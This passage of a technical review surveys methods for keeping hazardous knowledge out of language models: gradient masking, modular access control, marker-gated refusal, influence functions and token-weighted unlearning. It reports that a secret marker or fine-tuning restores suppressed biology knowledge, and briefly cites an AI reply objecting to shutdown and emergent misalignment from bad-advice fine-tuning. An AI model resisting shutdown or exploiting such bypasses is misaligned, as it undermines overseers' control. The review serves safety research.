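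In the experiment with English and Spanish children's stories, Shilov and colleagues assigned Spanish to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured how much of it leaked into the rest of the network. To measure this, they trained ordinary models on the English stories plus known amounts of Spanish and looked for the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish as the rest of the network.

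leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

In one run, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because every token it misses goes into ordinary training. Leakage in the largest model, with 64 million parameters, stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models.

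The researchers also found that when the model read text without any masks, Spanish mainly changed the removable parameters and English mainly changed the others. This is direct evidence for absorption, but Spanish is a very easy case because its words hardly overlap with English, while a hazardous biology paper shares most of its vocabulary with a harmless one.

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. An automatic classifier had labelled articles containing 3.7% of the tokens as biology. A narrow filter dropped only these articles. A strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which would contain much of the remaining biology. Selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. On the neighbouring subjects, the masked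 model did better than the one trained with the strict filter and worse than the one trained with the narrow filter.

The method again weakened the model's other abilities. On general subjects, the model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% less compute (the paper also gives 6%). The drop was larger in the story experiment. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the final model predicted English only about as well as a filtered model 80% of the way through training. A developer with accurate labels would probably do better to filter.

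Restoring the deleted biology knowledge by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering and slightly more than the 85 million needed after narrow filtering. After RMU, it took only 13 million. Knowledge that leaks in small amounts doesn't seem to give an attacker much to recover, at least in a model this small.

### Separate modules for separate hazards

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several hazards at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer. Text on virology always trains the virology module but only sometimes trains the shared parameters (half the time in the main experiment). The developer can then switch each module on or off when the model is in use, for example by turning on the virology module only for verified virologists.

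The main model had 800 million parameters and was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus roughly 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialist code. With full labels, switching off a subject's module gave nearly the same result as filtering that subject out of the training data. The researchers tested five combinations, which took one training run instead of five. Training a model without the flagged text and then adding a small detachable module for each subject is simpler and did about as well, except when the researchers switched on several modules together, where it did worse.

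The methods differed more when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. They compared the methods by compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model needed to reach the same loss on the removed subjects, so lower is better. The ratio was 0.60 after removal with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering or the simpler modules, which both had to treat unlabelled text as harmless. Even 0.60 is fairly high, partly because a model can learn from general text much of what it needs to predict a virology paper. Roland and colleagues still regard filtering as the gold standard when all the data is labelled.

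The researchers tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. They ran the two largest sizes only once each. In their plain-language account, they list instruction tuning as an open problem, so it's unclear whether the separation would last through the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any Claude model and warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

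The labels in these experiments were also missing at random. Real classifiers make systematic mistakes, and absorption might fail for the passages they always miss. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments with monitors that have systematic blind spots, on models with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. These experiments add removable modules to a finished model to capture unwanted behaviour, so they don't show whether absorption would withstand systematic mistakes for knowledge acquired in pretraining.

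A related design avoids hazard labels during training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) assigns each source of text, such as a Wikipedia article, its own subset of neurons from a common pool. A developer who later decides that a source is hazardous can leave out or erase that source's neurons, but still has to find every source that teaches the hazard.

### Marking hazardous sentences

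Lee and colleagues leave hazardous knowledge in the model. Their two-stage method, Token Inoculation, trains the model to give hazardous answers after a special marker and to refuse when the marker is absent.

First, they continue training a finished model on 5,000 papers from the WMDP biology forget set, mixed with 10,000 general documents. They score each sentence for hazard with their keyword-based measure and insert the marker before every sentence that scores above a threshold. They mask the loss on the marker, so the model learns to read it but not to write it.

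Second, they fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, each with the marker just before the correct answer. They add 500 of the same questions without the marker, paired with refusals, and about 7,000 harmless examples. During deployment, the provider leaves the marker out, so the model should refuse hazardous questions and answer the rest.

The table shows multiple-choice results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The MMLU average again covers only biology, virology and the subjects outside science and engineering. Plain refusal training used the same refusals and harmless examples but left out the hazardous answers.

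| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU average |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |

The model trained with Token Inoculation scored below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Plain refusal training suppressed more of the hazard but also made the model refuse many harmless questions. It refused 97 of the 166 virology questions, compared with 33 after Token Inoculation.

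Plain refusal training was also inconsistent. Its combined score for safety and utility averaged 0.42 in this comparison, with a standard deviation of 0.35 over three runs, and 0.64 in a separate breakdown of the method's parts. Token Inoculation scored 0.83 in both. On Phi-4-14B, its advantage by this measure was small, with a score of 0.79 compared with 0.76 for plain refusal training.

The combined score on Qwen2.5-14B depended on the threshold for marking sentences in the first stage. It was 0.70 with no sentences marked and peaked at 0.83 with 40.5% marked. The model answered more hazardous questions when fewer sentences were marked, and did worse on virology when more were. When the model had to write out its answers, the best share was about 64.5%, so a developer would have to adjust the labels to the kind of questions people ask.

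### Written answers and who holds the marker

Multiple-choice scores don't measure what a model would write, so Lee and colleagues also asked the same questions without answer options and had a language model judge the replies. Three language models also checked each reply to a hazardous question for usable detail, and a reply counted as containing it if any of the three found some. The percentages come from one run per method.

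| Method | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Hazardous questions refused | Replies with usable detail | Virology questions answered correctly | Virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 42.7 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Plain refusal training | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 8.4 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |

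After RMU, the model answered almost any question, but most of its answers were wrong. On the 142 questions whose correct answers the judges considered most hazardous, 38.7% of its replies contained usable detail, compared with 8.5% after Token Inoculation. Plain refusal training had the lowest rate.

The model trained with Token Inoculation still refused almost a third of the harmless virology questions. The loss was also larger when Lee and colleagues formatted multiple-choice questions as a chat. The model's biology score fell from 89.6% to 66.4%, and it refused a fifth of the biology questions. Its score on subjects outside science and engineering rose from 79.4% to 89.2%, so an average would hide much of the damage. Since people mostly use these models through chat, the chat figures probably better show what users would lose.

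The method assumes that the provider keeps the model's weights private and controls the text the model receives. With the marker inserted at the start of its reply, the model answered 80.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, slightly more than before treatment. This could be useful for approved researchers, but anyone who downloaded the model could get the same knowledge. Lee and colleagues exclude this case and say that an open model would need further defences.

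Typing the marker into a question does not help a user get past the model's refusals. On Qwen2.5-14B, it raised the refusal rate on hazardous questions from 86.3% to 88.8%. When the provider's software split the typed marker into ordinary tokens, that rate rose to 97.3%, but the model then also refused 77.7% of virology questions.

### Whether refusal needs knowledge

Lee and colleagues believe their method works because the model knows what it is refusing. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers among the hazardous answers in fine-tuning from 30% to 100%, in five steps with five runs each. They kept everything else the same and measured how selectively each model refused:

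selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on virology questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

A model that refused both kinds of question equally often would score 0, and one that refused only hazardous questions would score 1. For the written answers in the table above, the score is 1 − 30.1/87.9 = 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 1 − 48.2/94.7 = 0.49 for plain refusal training.

Selectivity rose with the number of hazardous questions a model could still answer when it had the marker. The rank correlation was 0.54 over 24 runs, where 1 would mean the two rankings agreed exactly, and 0.68 over 15 further runs with long written answers. The relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but it leaves a lot of the variation between runs unexplained.

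The experiment also didn't include a model that had never learned the subject. Qwen2.5-14B could answer 79.2% of the hazardous questions before this training, and the researchers made the less knowledgeable models by teaching them wrong answers. Training a model on falsehoods about viruses may affect refusal differently from never training it on text about them.

Rathi and Radford tested whether models that had read very little about medicine could learn to refuse health questions. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions while answering everyday instructions, then tested them on new examples of both, with three runs for each model. If refusal required medical knowledge, the models trained without medical text should have learned it worst.

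The model trained with token removal, which saw a hidden marker in place of each medical token, refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model but didn't refuse noticeably more everyday instructions. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. Document filtering did poorly because that model refused everyday instructions almost as often as health questions.

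Rathi and Radford suggest that the model trained with removal had an easier task because it only had to detect and refuse questions containing words it had never been trained on. This would also explain why the other filtered models did less well. Masking leaves the medical words visible as context, and document filtering leaves them in the many documents that pass the filter, so both kinds of model have had more exposure to those words.

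However, unfamiliarity can only identify a subject as a whole, not distinguish two topics that are both unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford checked this by training simple classifiers on their models' hidden states. The classifiers could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models.

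The two studies are therefore compatible. Lee and colleagues asked a model to distinguish between neighbouring topics, refusing some questions about viruses and answering others that use much the same words. Rathi and Radford asked for the refusal of all health questions but not everyday instructions, which a model can learn without knowing any medicine. The evidence that knowledge helps a model distinguish between neighbouring topics is moderate and comes from one research group and one model.

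Work on toxic language supports the idea that models need exposure to some hazards. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that adding 10% toxic text to pretraining made a model's output more toxic but made the model easier to correct. On one measure, toxicity rose from 41.4 with clean data to 49.5 with toxic data, then fell to 29.1 with a prompt against toxicity. With both prompting and a method that adjusts hidden states, the model trained with toxic text was less toxic than the one trained without it.

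This is because toxicity has a less distinctive vocabulary than medicine. Most words in a toxic message also appear in harmless ones, so a model trained only on clean text can't identify the message as toxic from its individual words. It has to learn how people use them together. Dangerous biology seems to lie in between, since some of its terms are rare enough to stand out, but much of its vocabulary also appears in virology textbooks.

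The methods also differ in what happens when a refusal fails. After Token Inoculation, the model still gave correct answers to 5.3% of the hazardous questions in the written test, because it still had the knowledge and withheld it only by refusing. When a model trained with token filtering fails to refuse a health question, it usually gives a wrong or incoherent answer. Such an answer is safer if the question is about a weapon, but it could harm a patient who believes it.

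## Estimating which training tokens influence a behaviour

Content labels can miss influential tokens that don't look hazardous. An influence estimate instead starts from a trained model's behaviour, such as giving a particular answer, and traces it back to the training text that made it more likely.

### French from English web pages

GPT-2 learned basic French from scraps in English documents, an early sign that a few scattered tokens can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford cite this as one reason to filter tokens instead of documents. A filter that sorted pages by language would have kept a mostly English page that quoted a French sentence.

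This observation doesn't show which phrases mattered, or how much. Measuring that directly would mean retraining the model once without each phrase, which would take far too much compute, so researchers estimate the effect instead.

### The influence formula

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how a behaviour would change if one training item counted slightly more. The standard formula is

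influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here f measures the behaviour, usually as the log-probability of a chosen answer to a chosen prompt. θ stands for the trained model's parameters, z for the training item and L(z, θ) for the model's loss on that item. ∇ means the gradient, taken over all the parameters. H is the Hessian, which describes how the average training loss curves around θ. Its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the estimated change in directions where moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the training data. The raised T means to multiply matching entries and add the results. The minus sign appears because training moves parameters against the gradient of the loss.

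A positive score means extra weight on z would make the answer more likely. Multiplying the score by the extra weight gives the estimated change in f. For one more copy of a text in a training set of N texts, the extra weight is 1/N.

The influence score of a text, like its loss and gradient, is a sum with one term per token. Suppose a model has only two parameters, f has the gradient (2, 1), and H is diagonal with curvatures of 4 and 1. Dividing the gradient by the curvatures gives (0.5, 1). The table applies this to the text "Take aspirin for pain", with invented loss gradients.

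| Token | Gradient of its loss | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Take | (0.2, 0.1) | −0.2 |
| aspirin | (−0.4, −0.6) | 0.8 |
| for | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.0 |
| pain | (−0.6, −0.2) | 0.5 |
| Whole text | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.1 |

For "aspirin", the calculation is −(0.5 × −0.4 + 1 × −0.6) = 0.8.

### What a token's score leaves out

This split credits each token only as a prediction target. The 0.5 for "pain" might depend entirely on the drug's name appearing earlier in the context, but "aspirin" gets none of that credit. A token's score therefore estimates the effect of masking its loss, not the effect of removing the token from the context.

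Grosse, Bae and colleagues made the first token-level estimates for models with billions of parameters, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They mostly used a slightly different split, which credits the position where the parameter update occurs. That update reflects all the earlier tokens and the errors on all the later ones. This split also shifts the credit back one token, so if what matters is learning to predict "George" in "President George Washington", "President" gets the high score. For the question about what water consists of, it highlighted the word "of".

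Grosse and colleagues also worked out separate scores for a token's two roles, as target and as context. For the target role, they nudged the model's parameters in the direction that favours the answer and measured how much each training token's log-probability changed, which scores every token at once. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also scores tokens by a change in log-probability, but it takes the absolute value, so its scores don't show whether a token helps or hinders the behaviour. For the context role, Grosse and colleagues imagined setting the numbers that represent the input token to zero, but admitted that they had found no satisfying definition of erasing an input.

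### Influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is far too large to compute for a language model. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent. They studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For most of their results, they searched at least 10 million training passages of 512 tokens each. This was only a fraction of the training text, because computing gradients for all of it would have taken as much computation as the original training.

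No single passage explained an answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. Within a passage, the influence could come mainly from one phrase or sentence, a finding that Rathi and Radford build on.

The passages with the most estimated influence on a response were less obviously related to it in larger models. One test used a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top passages shared little with the reply except words such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest, one of the top passages described a man dying of thirst in a desert and facing a snake. A classifier for text about AI would be unlikely to flag that passage.

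The order of the text also mattered a good deal. For a question about translating English into Chinese, a passage with each English sentence before its Chinese translation had an influence of 0.116. Reversing the order reduced the influence to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Chinese text alone. Both versions state the same things, so any sensible content label would be the same for both.

Two of the researchers' observations complicate filtering by token. Passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens often looked irrelevant, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this was an error or a real effect. They also learned little from whether an individual token's score was positive or negative, although filtering requires deciding which tokens to remove.

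### Why a learned fact can get no credit

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a test with known answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. Only the documents they had written could have taught the model these facts, so a good attribution method should rank those documents first. They measured each method's recall, which is the share of those documents that appeared among its top-ranked results.

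Most gradient-based methods did badly, and the better ones got worse as the number of documents per fact increased. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 with one document per fact to 0.45 with 50. A plain keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented names were distinctive.

One cause was that a score for the whole document averaged the few tokens containing the evidence for a fact with all the others, which obscured their influence. The other was that the ordinary loss's gradient includes a factor of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor can leave the tokens that taught the fact most successfully with almost no credit. Yu and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)), whose gradient points in the same direction but doesn't include that factor.

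The table shows recall for the simplest method, which compares gradients without using the Hessian, on one model trained with distracting documents.

| Tokens counted | Ordinary loss | Negative log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Top 10 per document | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Changing the loss also changed which tokens ranked highest. In documents about invented sorting rules, the names of the items being sorted ranked highest under the ordinary loss, while the words for the outcome, which were the answer to the question, ranked highest under the log-odds. A list of "the most influential tokens" therefore depends heavily on the choice of loss, which is unrelated to the text.

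### Agreement with retraining

The most direct way to test an estimate is to change the training data and retrain the model. Grosse and colleagues thought this would take too much compute, so they compared their scores with the solution to a related problem, in which a finished model is adjusted to give one training item extra weight, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The EK-FAC scores matched that solution well, but this doesn't show that removing the item before training would have the predicted effect.

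*Bergson* compares the methods more directly. It fine-tunes GPT-2 on Wikipedia text 400 times, leaving out different parts of the data each time, and measures how well each method's scores predict the results on 50 test passages.

| Method | How it works | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works backwards through every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Approximates the training run in a few segments | 0.39 |
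| EK-FAC | Uses only the final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses only the final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC estimates the influence of training tokens almost exactly, but it requires controlling and recording the training run, so outsiders can use it only on their own fine-tuning. The biosecurity test in *Bergson* used MAGIC. Methods that need less compute could be applied to a pretraining corpus, but their estimates agree only weakly with the results of retraining.

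A method whose scores correlate weakly over random subsets can still help find the items that matter most. Yu and colleagues also removed the top-ranked documents from an existing set of facts and retrained. When they removed the most documents, accuracy on the facts fell by 30% with standard EK-FAC scores and by 46% with their two changes. Nearly all the improvement on this test came from the new loss. Counting only the top ten tokens changed the drop by six points at most, which suggests that the evidence is less concentrated in ordinary text than in their invented documents.

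### Finding unsafe training examples

Most research on unsafe data scores whole examples. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed unsafe conversations from ToxicChat (97 examples) and XSTest-Response (65) into about 41,600 harmless ones. They then scored each prompt and response as a unit by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient of known unsafe examples.

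The researchers first tried tracing the model's own unsafe replies, but this worked badly for long replies because most of the tokens were harmless and outweighed the unsafe ones. They switched to a small set of unsafe training examples that a content classifier had suggested and people had checked. The method therefore still needed content labels to start.

The table shows the results of retraining Llama-3-8B without the 100 highest-scoring examples. WildGuard and Llama-Guard are content classifiers. An attack succeeds if an unsafe prompt gets an unsafe reply.

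| Method for choosing 100 examples | ToxicChat: unsafe examples caught | ToxicChat: attacks that succeeded | XSTest: unsafe examples caught | XSTest: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 93.3% | – | 50% |
| Llama-Guard | 33 | 90.0% | 57 | 50% |
| WildGuard | 46 | 90.0% | 59 | 15% |
| Gradient matching | 51 | 86.7% | 57 | 5% |

On XSTest, gradient matching and Llama-Guard caught the same number of unsafe examples, but the retrained models behaved very differently. Perhaps gradient matching caught the examples that did the most damage. However, the tests used only 30 prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest, and the gap between WildGuard and gradient matching on XSTest is two prompts. Chance differences between training runs could also explain some of the result.

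Attribution is more clearly useful where no classifier exists. Pan and colleagues added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 short biographies labelled with occupations. Removing the 100 examples ranked highest by gradient matching reduced the bias of a second model, Gemma-2-9B, from 0.08 to 0.02 on a scale where 0 means equal treatment. Llama-3-8B's bias fell only from 0.16 to 0.14. Removing examples chosen by similarity of meaning, rather than by gradient matching, raised Llama's bias to 0.28.

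Other comparisons with WildGuard mildly favour attribution. In the "homogeneous" setting of *DATE-LM* (2025), removing the 30 examples with the highest attribution scores made models safer than removing WildGuard's top 30. But *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that no attribution method in that benchmark was best at every task.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. WildGuard labels the bad advice as unsafe, so its yes-or-no label can't show which examples do the most harm. Its probabilities still ranked the examples well enough to be a strong baseline. According to *Bergson*, an earlier study of the same problem found that filtering by attribution reduced misalignment about as much as filtering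 with WildGuard, and sometimes more.

### Tracing a refusal to its training pairs

The behaviour in the formula can be something other than an answer. *Concept Influence* (2026) traces training data to interpretable concepts inside the model. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) traces training data to a simple formula that predicts when a model will refuse.

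The formula for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct uses 75 sparse autoencoder features, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with refusal. The researchers took 200 training pairs, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers. For each pair, they made one small training update and calculated how the 75 weights would change. The weights can change because the model now represents requests differently, or because it has become more or less inclined to refuse the same requests.

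Many pairs mainly affected features they had no obvious connection with. Retraining without such pairs improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full set. However, the formula describes the model's refusals poorly. On a mix of harmful and harmless requests, it predicted 69.6% of the model's decisions correctly, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common decision. On a balanced set of harmful requests, it predicted 63.9% correctly, compared with 50% for always guessing the same decision.

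Each score also applies to a whole pair, so it doesn't show which words of the request or refusal had the effect. Attribution over the words of a prompt is a separate technique.

### Acting on influential tokens during pretraining

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) come closest to filtering pretraining text by token influence. They trained models with up to a billion parameters on a billion tokens of web text and tried to make them less toxic.

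Scoring whole documents did not work well. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but worsened perplexity by 21%. The highest-scoring documents were full of words such as "the", which help a model write toxic sentences only because they help it write any sentence.

Coalson and colleagues took the average gradient for toxic continuations, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and scored each token against the difference. Choosing the highest-scoring tokens was ineffective, so they kept the tokens with the top 1% of scores and ranked documents by how many of these tokens they contained and how high the scores were. They then worked down the ranking, selecting these tokens and the ones immediately before and after each, until they had 2% of the training text.

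This rule favours documents with many influential tokens. It suits toxic language, which tends to cluster, but it could easily miss a single French phrase in an English document.

They trained the model against the chosen tokens, rather than masking them, by reversing the sign of the ordinary loss. The table gives results for a one-billion-parameter model. A prompt counts as producing toxic text if at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. The last column shows accuracy at predicting the final word of a story passage.

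| Treatment | Prompts producing toxic text | Perplexity | Final-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Documents with banned words removed | 44.8% | 18.48 | 49.8% |
| Documents flagged by a classifier removed | 35.7% | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| Influential tokens penalised | 6.5% | 22.22 | 46.4% |

The drop in toxicity is large, but the comparison changes both how harmful text is identified and how it is handled. The filters removed whole documents, while the influence method penalised single tokens. Penalising the tokens that a good classifier flags might have worked as well.

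The penalty is also harsher than the unlikelihood loss in SLUNG, because it pushes hardest on tokens that already have low probability under the model. This may partly explain the worse perplexity. Coalson and colleagues attribute the larger losses in their bigger models to the small amount of training data. When they applied the method to models that had already finished pretraining, perplexity rose by at most 0.5% and toxicity still fell by a factor of three to five.

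### Whether influence beats a content label

The text that influences a behaviour can differ from the text that describes it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which influential passages supported a fact without stating it, for example by making the model familiar with a name or with the kind of answer a question calls for. A classifier that looks for the fact itself would miss these passages.

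When an influence score and a content classifier disagree, the influence score may be wrong. A high score for "the" or "of" can reflect an approximation error, credit that belongs to another token, or a real effect, and only retraining can distinguish them. None of the studies described here ranks the tokens of the same hazardous text by both methods, then retrains to see which ranking removes more of the ability.

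No published study has filtered pretraining text by token influence at scale. Coalson and colleagues used a billion tokens, less than 0.2% of what O'Brien and colleagues used for each model in *Deep Ignorance*. Matlin and colleagues add that Coalson and colleagues reused the same chosen tokens for every model, so the study doesn't establish whether the approach works on new text. They also say any comparison with low-compute token classifiers should count the compute needed to calculate the influence scores.

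That amount of computation may be manageable. Scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one high-end graphics chip, but Coalson and colleagues cut this to 7.5 hours by using faster arithmetic and a 160-million-parameter model. The small model chose tokens about as well as the large ones. At that rate, scoring the 550 billion tokens used in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 4,100 chip-hours.

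A small model is unlikely to work as well for tracing hazardous knowledge as for tracing toxicity. Even a model with 160 million parameters writes toxic text, so there is a behaviour to trace. But it would probably only guess at questions about virology, and Matlin and colleagues warn that attribution is of limited use when a model scores near chance. A developer would need a model that already had the dangerous ability before they could find the tokens that produced it.

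## Choosing which tokens to unlearn

To make a model unlearn hazardous content, the developer again has to decide which tokens to act on. RMU treats all tokens in the forget set alike, but newer methods give each token its own weight. Researchers have tested these newer methods mostly on invented biographies, where the words that hold the information are fairly easy to identify.

### A weight for every token

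Most of these methods minimise a loss of the same form:

total loss = Σ retain loss(t) + Σ z(t) × forget loss(t)

The first sum runs over the tokens of the retain set and the second over the tokens of the forget set, and z(t) is the token weight. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss. The simplest forget loss is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, log p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. Minimising it lowers p. Researchers call this gradient ascent because it increases the ordinary loss.

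Gradient ascent on every token of a text to be unlearned damages the model, because the text also contains words the model needs elsewhere. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) calls a token forget-specific if it carries the information to be removed, as names, dates and quantities often do. Structural tokens, such as function words and punctuation, are ones the model would produce even if it had never seen the text. Ideally, each token would have a label z, equal to 1 for forget-specific tokens and 0 for structural ones. Such labels are rarely available, so each method has to estimate them.

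### Invented authors and real people

The usual test is TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote about 200 fictional authors, 20 for each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors without losing the rest. They can also fine-tune a second copy on only the other authors, which shows how a model behaves if it never learned the material.

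RWKU is closer to practice because it uses real public figures whom a model learned about in pretraining. The forget texts are paragraphs about these people, but RWKU tests the model with separate questions, so the model has to forget a fact even in a form that didn't appear in the forget texts.

One TOFU question asks which genre the Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim mostly wrote in. The answer is "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired." Only "Love Inspired" is new information, so a good method would put nearly all its weight on those two words.

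### Comparing two auxiliary models

One way to find forget-specific tokens is to ask which ones a model can predict only if it has seen the forget set. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, train two auxiliary models, for example one on all the data and one on the retain set only. Their method, Selective Unlearning, compares the probabilities p₁ and p₂ that the two models give each token:

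z = 1 if |p₁ − p₂| > γ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold γ is set by trial. If the first model gives "Love" a probability of 0.60 and the second gives it 0.05, the difference is 0.55. Both models would give "of" much the same probability. The method also penalises the two tokens on each side of a selected token, because this helped remove whole phrases in early experiments. Selecting "Love" would also penalise "genre", "of" and the full stop.

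Wan and colleagues tried both seven-billion-parameter language models and n-gram models as auxiliaries. N-gram models predict a word from the few words before it, and these took up only about 20 megabytes. They tested the method on TOFU and on MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles. On MUSE-News, the original model scored 0.55 on knowledge it was meant to keep. Gradient ascent on all forget tokens, combined with ordinary training on the retain set, cut this to 0.17. Selective Unlearning with n-gram models forgot a similar amount but preserved only slightly more of the knowledge meant to be kept, scoring 0.20. On TOFU, the corresponding score for retained authors fell from 0.46 to 0.39 after gradient ascent and to 0.44 after Selective Unlearning.

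The extra models require more compute, and one of them must not have seen the forget set. This is easy with TOFU, but when the knowledge is scattered through a pretraining corpus, the main difficulty is finding text that doesn't contain it.

### Confidence

The model's own probability for each token requires no extra model. Weighted gradient ascent, or WGA, uses

z = p^β

where β is a positive exponent that the developer chooses. As the model forgets a token, p falls and so does the weight, so training stops pushing on tokens that it has already suppressed. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, call this saturation. It controls how far the forgetting goes, but it gives the largest weights to the most predictable tokens, and many of those are words like "the".

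Yang and colleagues wanted to compare saturation with importance, meaning how much a token matters to the answer. They labelled every token in TOFU by hand, with four people reviewing each answer. The important tokens tended to have lower probabilities than the others, which suggested (1 − p)^β as a substitute for the hand labels. Their method, SatImp, multiplies the two kinds of weight:

z = p^β₁ × (1 − p)^β₂

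The SatImp weight is largest when p, the model's probability for the token, equals β₁/(β₁ + β₂). With exponents of 5 and 1, it peaks at 0.83, so SatImp gives the most weight to tokens that are fairly but not completely predictable. The weight depends on the model's confidence, which is only loosely related to what the token means.

Combining the two ideas did help. On Llama-2-7B, Yang and colleagues multiplied saturation weights by weights based on the hand labels, then measured how much of each answer the model could still reproduce. For retained authors, the combined weights scored 0.43, compared with 0.41 for the hand labels alone and 0.39 for saturation alone. With saturation alone, the model forgot slightly more of the material it was meant to unlearn.

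### Entropy

Two tokens can have the same probability for different reasons. A model may hesitate between "the" and "a", or between many possible genres. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, use entropy to distinguish these cases. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over every token v in its vocabulary:

H(t) = −Σᵥ p(v) × log p(v)

z(t) = n × H(t) / (sum of H over the answer)

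Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, so the weights average 1 and some are above 1. Koh and colleagues call the method entropy-guided token weighting (ETW).

The table shows confidence and entropy weights for the end of the answer about Aysha Al-Hashim, treating each word as one token. The probabilities are invented. For "the", "genre" and "of", all the remaining probability goes to one alternative. For "Love", it is spread evenly over eight alternatives, and for "Inspired", over ten. WGA uses an exponent of 1, and SatImp uses exponents of 5 and 1.

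| Token | Probability | WGA weight | SatImp weight | Entropy | ETW weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| genre | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| of | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.031 | 1.50 | 2.81 |
| Inspired | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.56 | 1.04 |

WGA gives "Love" the smallest weight of the five, which is the opposite of what a developer wants. SatImp ranks it below "the". Both methods give "the" and "Inspired" equal weight, because each token has a probability of 0.90. Ranking by entropy puts the two forget-specific tokens first. Koh and colleagues found the same with real weights. Of the seven methods they compared on this answer, only ETW singled out "Love Inspired". Lists of nouns or named entities also flagged words that repeat the question, such as "author".

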